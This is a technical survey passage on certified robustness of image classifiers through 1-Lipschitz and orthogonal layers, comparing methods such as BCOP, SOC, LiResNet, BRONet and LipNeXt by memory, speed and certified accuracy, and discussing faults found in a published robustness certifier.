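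Measured memory followed the formulas. For some methods it roughly doubled from one size to the next, in line with the number of channels. For BCOP, Cayley and LOT, the c² terms dominated, which makes these methods much harder to scale. The largest LOT network did not fit in 80 GB even on 32×32 images. According to the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, cutting Newton's method to two steps made the network fit, but its accuracy was no longer comparable to that of the other methods.

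After training, a program can compute the constrained weights once and store them. AOL and BCOP then classify images as fast as ordinary convolutions. CPL and SLL apply two convolutions per layer and SOC applies many, so all three are slower. Cayley and LOT also need extra memory after training because they store a matrix for every frequency.

LOT came first on Tiny ImageNet despite completing very few epochs, so speed alone does not explain the ranking. Prach and colleagues suggest that the most important factor is how easily a layer can leave its input unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC have something like a skip connection, and AOL and LOT start training close to the identity. BCOP and Cayley have neither feature. This explanation fits much of the table, although SLL does no better than AOL on three of the four datasets.

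On Imagenette, SOC lost its lead because it has to apply several convolutions to large feature maps. BCOP needed long training. Its second-largest network certified 15.6% of images after two hours and 80.1% after 24, while CPL's second-largest network rose from 73.5% to 82.4% over the same period. The fixed time budget also limited the largest networks, which completed fewer epochs, so the results do not show that 25 million parameters are enough.

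Prach and colleagues recommend CPL as the best overall choice, particularly for high-resolution images. They suggest SOC when training and prediction time matter less, and AOL or BCOP when predictions must be fast. But CPL is sensitive to its initial weights, and one CPL network for CIFAR-100 failed completely in the longer runs.

The high Imagenette figures come partly from an easy task and a very small radius. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change about 1,300 of the 196,608 input values by one brightness step each. Even on CIFAR-10, certification at this radius guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.65/255. The results also fall short of randomised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues used to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at three times the ℓ2 radius.

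More training data narrows this gap. The appendix lists a Lipschitz network with 49 million parameters, trained with additional images from a diffusion model, that reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 78.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

The guarantee also requires the code to enforce the limit correctly. Prach and colleagues left out an eighth method, ECO, because in their tests its published code produced layers that were not 1-Lipschitz. The software library *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) corrects an activation function whose original version had a Lipschitz constant of √2, which made certified radii too large.

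### Measured memory at 224×224

Boissin and colleagues measured how much memory orthogonal layers need on images of standard ImageNet size. Their own method, AOC, extends BCOP to convolutions with a stride. It combines a BCOP kernel with a second kernel whose side equals the stride. The patches under this second kernel do not overlap, so orthogonalising its flattened weights is enough. They also rewrote the construction to run in parallel. These are their figures for training ResNet-34, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, with batches of 128 images:

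| Convolution | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.7 GB | 137 ms |
| AOC | 5.3 GB | 239 ms |
| BCOP | 8.6 GB | 389 ms |
| SOC | 12.8 GB | 664 ms |
| Cayley | 19.0 GB | 584 ms |

AOC's extra memory stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 GB as the batch grew to 512 images, as expected for a calculation on the weights alone. With 512 images, AOC used 4% more memory and took 13% longer than standard convolutions. *Orthogonium* applies the same idea to SOC by computing the exponential once per weight update and storing it as a kernel, so the resources needed for the exponential no longer depend on the batch size. *LipSSD* (2026) uses AOC in an object detector, for a layer that the simpler flattened-kernel method does not support.

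The lower overhead also makes larger networks practical to train. Li and colleagues' original BCOP network had 2.6 million parameters and reached 58.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255. Boissin and colleagues used AOC to train a network with 41.3 million parameters, which reached 64.3% without extra data.

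## Certified training on full-size ImageNet images

Orthogonal layers can fit in memory at 224×224 pixels, but a certified classifier for 1,000 classes also needs a large network that trains well. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reported the first deterministic certified accuracy on full-size ImageNet photographs, 35.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. Earlier deterministic results came from images shrunk to 64×64. Two later systems, BRONet and LipNeXt, raised the figure to 41.2%. All three systems are Lipschitz networks.

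### A residual block with a tight bound

Their network, LiResNet, builds on GloRo, a training method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) introduced in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. GloRo leaves the weights free, computes the layers' Lipschitz constants at every training step and includes their product in the loss, so training itself keeps the product small. It also uses a separate constant for each pair of classes:

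Lip(j, i) = ‖w_j − w_i‖₂ × (product of the constants of all earlier layers),

where w_j and w_i are the last layer's weights for the two classes. A prediction of class j has a certificate at radius ε if its logit exceeds every rival's by more than ε × Lip(j, i). This pairwise constant is never larger than the factor √2 × Lip in the general formula.

Ordinary residual networks did badly with this method. A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a branch of two or three layers, and the usual bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 + Lip(g). That bound is exact only if, for the input that g stretches most, g's output points in the same direction as the input. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular. If g rotates its input by 90 degrees and halves its length, the block's true constant is √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12, but the bound is 1.5. Over 12 such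 blocks, the true constants multiply to 3.8 and the bounds to 130.

LiResNet puts a single convolution in the residual branch and moves the activation function outside the block. The sum x + Conv(x) is then equivalent to the same convolution with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself, so the program can estimate the block's Lipschitz constant directly. The block can represent only what a plain convolution can, but the skip connection helps gradients pass through many layers. On CIFAR-10, going from 6 to 18 blocks raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6%. An ordinary residual network stayed at about 60%. A plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% to 59.2% at 12 blocks and failed to train at 18.

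The second change was to the loss. GloRo's "not certified" class represents only the strongest rival, which changes often during training when there are many classes. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, the strongest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the training images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Before computing cross-entropy, the new loss, EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), raises every rival's logit, not just the strongest one's. It adds Lip(y, i) times the radius already certified against that rival, with the radius limited to between 0 and ε.

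For example, suppose every pairwise constant is 1, the target ε is 0.5 and the correct logit is 3. A rival logit of 2.6 has a certified radius of 0.4, so EMMA raises it to 3, a tie with the correct class. EMMA adds the full 0.5 to a rival of 1, raising it to 1.5. A rival of 3.2 already exceeds the correct logit, so EMMA leaves it unchanged and training focuses first on correct classification. EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by more than one percentage point on Tiny ImageNet but only by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes.

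### Patches keep the feature maps small

The ImageNet version takes 224×224 inputs but never computes a feature map at that resolution. Its first layer splits the image into patches of 14×14 pixels and turns each patch into 588 channel values, which gives a 16×16 map. Each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values, so the map has as many values as the image, 150,528, and takes 0.6 MB. A 64-channel map at full resolution would take 12.8 MB. The outputs of 12 blocks take about 7 MB per image. Hu and colleagues used batches of 1,024 on eight A100 cards, so these outputs take about 0.9 GB on each card.

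Patches also make memory use depend less on image size. For 448×448 images, patches of 28×28 pixels would give the same 16×16 map, and only the first layer's weights would grow, quadrupling to 1.4 million. The larger patches would lose detail, because the layer would have to compress each patch's 2,352 values into 588 channels.

Hu and colleagues trained the network for 400 epochs and report that it has 86 million parameters. *LipNeXt* lists a LiResNet with 51 million parameters and reports that it trains at 5.3 minutes per epoch on eight newer H100 cards, or about 35 hours for 400 epochs. Clean accuracy was 45.6%, far below that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

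The number of classes explains part of this. Hu and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet with a target radius of 1. Going from 100 classes to all 1,000 lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points, but lowered the certified network's clean and certified accuracy by about 30. They suggest that keeping a margin between every pair of classes is harder with more classes.

### BRONet's reflections

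Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, kept LiResNet's general layout and its 588 channels but made eight of the 14 main convolutions orthogonal. Their layer turns a free matrix V, which has fewer columns than rows, into

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves the vector's length. If V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), and both vectors have length √10. Unlike the LOT and SOC layers, this layer needs no iterative approximation. A single layer can represent only some orthogonal matrices, but a deep network combines many such layers.

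For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula separately at each spatial frequency, as Cayley and LOT layers do. For c channels on an s×s map, the calculation stores about 2s²c² values per layer. With 588 channels on a 16×16 map, that is 0.7 GB per layer and 5.7 GB for all eight layers, regardless of batch size. On a 224×224 map, a single layer would take 139 GB, so BRONet has to divide images of this size into patches.

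Lai and colleagues also changed the loss to logit annealing, which multiplies Prach and Lampert's offset cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset. The factor is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so images with large margins almost stop influencing training. They reason that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin, so it should use that capacity on images that still need one.

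BRONet has 86 million parameters and trained for 400 epochs on eight H100 cards, which takes about 70 hours at the speed *LipNeXt* reports. It reached 49.3% clean accuracy and certified 37.6% of images at 36/255, 27.9% at 72/255 and 19.6% at 108/255. The new loss improved certified accuracy more than the orthogonal layers did. A retrained LiResNet certified 35.3% of images at 36/255. Adding the new loss raised that to 36.6%, then a pooling layer without weights raised it to 37.1%, and the orthogonal layers raised it to 37.6%.

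### LipNeXt removes the convolutions

BRONet's layers need c² values for every position in the feature map, which rules out very wide networks. At 4,096 channels, one layer would take 34 GB even on a 16×16 map. Kai Hu, who had led the work on LiResNet, and two colleagues got rid of this term in *LipNeXt* by giving up convolutions. Each block works as follows:

1. It adds a learned number at each position and multiplies the channel values there by an orthogonal matrix R.
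2. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels one position up and equal shares down, left and right. Values that leave one edge come back at the opposite edge, and the remaining three-quarters of the channels stay in place.
3. It multiplies by Rᵀ, which would undo the first multiplication if nothing had moved.
4. It multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels.

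The shifts and multiplications preserve distances, and taking absolute values never increases them, so every block is 1-Lipschitz. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6% at a perturbation radius of 36/255, because information could no longer pass between positions inside the blocks.

*LipNeXt* justifies the shifts with a theorem that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. To preserve length, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several non-zero weights, a copy could be shifted so that its last non-zero weight landed on the original's first. No other non-zero weights would overlap, so the two would not be perpendicular. This argument needs an image nearly twice as wide as the kernel, a condition the theorem leaves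 out. On a row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. The theorem does hold for 3×3 kernels on maps of ordinary size.

A LipNeXt block with c channels has 2c² weights at any resolution. LipNeXt also replaces LiResNet's final dense layers, whose first matrix grows with the feature map, with a pooling step that has no weights. Only the activations and a set of learned numbers, one per position, still grow with the map. With 4,096 channels and 32 blocks, the network has 1.07 billion weights. Its optimiser keeps six arrays with one value per weight, including gradients and running averages, which would take about 26 GB at four bytes per value. *LipNeXt* reports neither its peak memory nor its input resolution on ImageNet.

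LipNeXt updates its orthogonal matrices directly in a way that keeps them orthogonal, whereas other methods recompute theirs from free parameters during training. An ordinary gradient step would break orthogonality, so the optimiser multiplies each matrix by a small rotation exp(A), where A is a skew-symmetric matrix derived from the gradient. With learning rates of around 0.001, A is usually tiny, and the first terms of the series, I + A + A²/2, are accurate enough. The optimiser stops at these terms only when the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most 0.05. At that limit, the shortened series stretches a vector by at most two parts in ten million. Because such errors build up over thousands of steps, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

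LipNeXt can also train in bfloat16, a two-byte number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, because its orthogonal multiplications and shifts keep the values at a stable size. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in bfloat16 and needed four bytes per number. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which use about as much memory as eight-byte arithmetic. The billion-parameter LipNeXt trains faster per epoch than BRONet, which is about a twelfth of its size.

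The table lists clean accuracy and then certified accuracy on ImageNet. The times are for eight H100 cards. LipNeXt used a separately trained network for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Minutes per epoch | ε = 36/255 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | none | 5.3 | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | none | 10.5 | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
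| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | – | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | none | 8.9 | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 17.8 | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The largest gain, 8.2 points at a radius of 1, is over LiResNet, which is older and has less than a twentieth as many parameters. At a radius of 36/255, the larger LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained without generated images, but only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with them. Randomised smoothing is still far more accurate at a radius of 1, where Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% with probabilistic certificates.

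### What parameters and data add

In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. This multiplied the parameter count by 16, so each doubling of parameters added about 1.8 points, and the gains had not levelled off. Adding depth helped less. At 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 64 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and doubling the depth to 128 blocks brought no further improvement.

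CIFAR-10 has too few training images for larger networks. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images added to the training data, a network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy. That rate can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Lai and colleagues added four million generated images to the 50,000 real ones, which is more than six doublings, and BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 70.6% to 78.3%. Five points per doubling would have raised it above 100%. Generated images probably improve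 accuracy less than new photographs would, since the generator learned from the same training set.

Adversarial training shows how much computation this route can require. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million generated images, which reached 74% accuracy under attack, without certificates. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted to these experiments predicts a maximum accuracy under attack of about 90%, which would take around 10³⁰ operations to reach.

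### Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Transformers scale well in other areas of machine learning, but their central operation, attention, does not fit this kind of certificate. An attention layer replaces each token (for images, a vector that represents a patch) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

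A small example shows why no constant is large enough. If three tokens have the values 0, t and −t, and the layer scores each pair by its product, the first token's scores are all 0. It therefore gives every token a weight of one third, and its output is 0. If the first token changes from 0 to a tiny δ, its weight on t rises, its weight on −t falls, and its output changes by about (1/3 + 2t²/3) × δ. This is about 67δ for t = 10 and 6,667δ for t = 100. Real images have a limited brightness range, so a finite constant exists for them, but it may be too large to certify anything.

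Researchers have built several Lipschitz versions of attention. One scores pairs by their squared distance, but its known bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Hu and colleagues tried several transformer designs on CIFAR-10, and one with Lipschitz attention certified 56.6% of images at a radius of 36/255. Replacing attention with fixed mixing weights and using linear residual blocks raised this to 63.3%, while LiResNet certified more than 66%. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

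### Faults in a certifier

A Lipschitz certificate is reliable only if the program that computes the constant is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable faults in GloRo's published code.

The first bug affects networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes cancel out, so the network behaves as before, but the bug made the program compute much too small a constant. The program reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Someone could use the same trick to publish a fragile network with a high certified accuracy.

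The second fault was that the program certified any input whose logits were all equal, whatever the radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input. The third fault comes from rounding, which can turn the constant of a network with tiny weights into 0.

Even with the bugs fixed, GloRo and LiResNet could overstate the certified radius because they estimate each layer's Lipschitz constant with power iteration. This method repeatedly applies WᵀW to a random vector and measures how much W stretches the result. No vector can be stretched by more than the true constant, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. For example, if W doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, its constant is 2, but the estimates starting from (1, 1) are 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. Estimates 1% too low in each of 12 layers would make the certified radius about 13% too large.

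Gram iteration approaches the constant from above. It replaces W with WᵀW several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then takes further square roots to undo the repeated squaring. For the same matrix, it gives 2.24, then 2.03, then 2.001. Tobler and colleagues implemented it in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a mathematical specification. Their program uses exact fractions and adds an allowance for the error whenever it rounds a number.

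This safety hardly reduced accuracy. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 was 35.95%, 0.22 points lower than with GloRo's own code. However, the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it took hours to compute the constants for CIFAR-10. Memory would also be a problem for large images, because the first layer's WᵀW has d² entries for d inputs, which is 9.4 million for CIFAR-10 but 22.7 billion for ImageNet. Starting with WWᵀ, which has the same largest eigenvalue, would avoid this when the layer has far fewer units than inputs.

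Layers that are orthogonal in theory can have similar faults. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's iterative calculation could converge to a non-orthogonal matrix, even after 50 steps. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, whose guarantee depends on low-precision arithmetic. If rounding let each of its 32 blocks stretch distances by 0.5%, the whole network's Lipschitz constant would be 1.17 instead of 1.

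Training in low precision does not by itself invalidate a certificate, because the certificate concerns only the finished network. A developer could convert the final weights to a more precise format, compute upper bounds on the layers' Lipschitz constants and allow for rounding errors in the logits. The program that makes the predictions would need the same treatment, since a proof for one version of the arithmetic does not automatically cover another.

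### What a certificate means for security

Cullen and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply security, partly because an attacked image and an ordinary difficult image can both fail to get a certificate, and certification can't distinguish between them. At 36/255, the larger LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of images correctly but certifies only 41.2%. A system that rejected every uncertified prediction would therefore discard more than a quarter of its correct ones, even if nobody attacked it.

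Cullen and colleagues also warn that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification methods and that users may expect too much from the word "guaranteed". The radii on ImageNet support this concern. Changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by one brightness step produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, which even a radius of 1 does not cover. Turning a black 20×20-pixel square white produces a perturbation with a norm of about 35.

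The first objection has a partial answer. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the image that reaches the system has a certificate with a radius of at least ε. The original image must then lie inside the certified ball, so the attacker has not changed the prediction, and the system does not need to detect whether an attack took place. The argument fails if the attacker can make larger changes or other kinds of changes, such as rotations.

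Certified accuracy also tends to understate how well a network resists attacks. Lai and colleagues tested a medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the network had 69.9% certified accuracy and 76.1% accuracy under attack. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%. Some of this resistance carries over to ℓ∞ attacks. A larger BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy at radius 2/255, but only 21.0% at 8/255.
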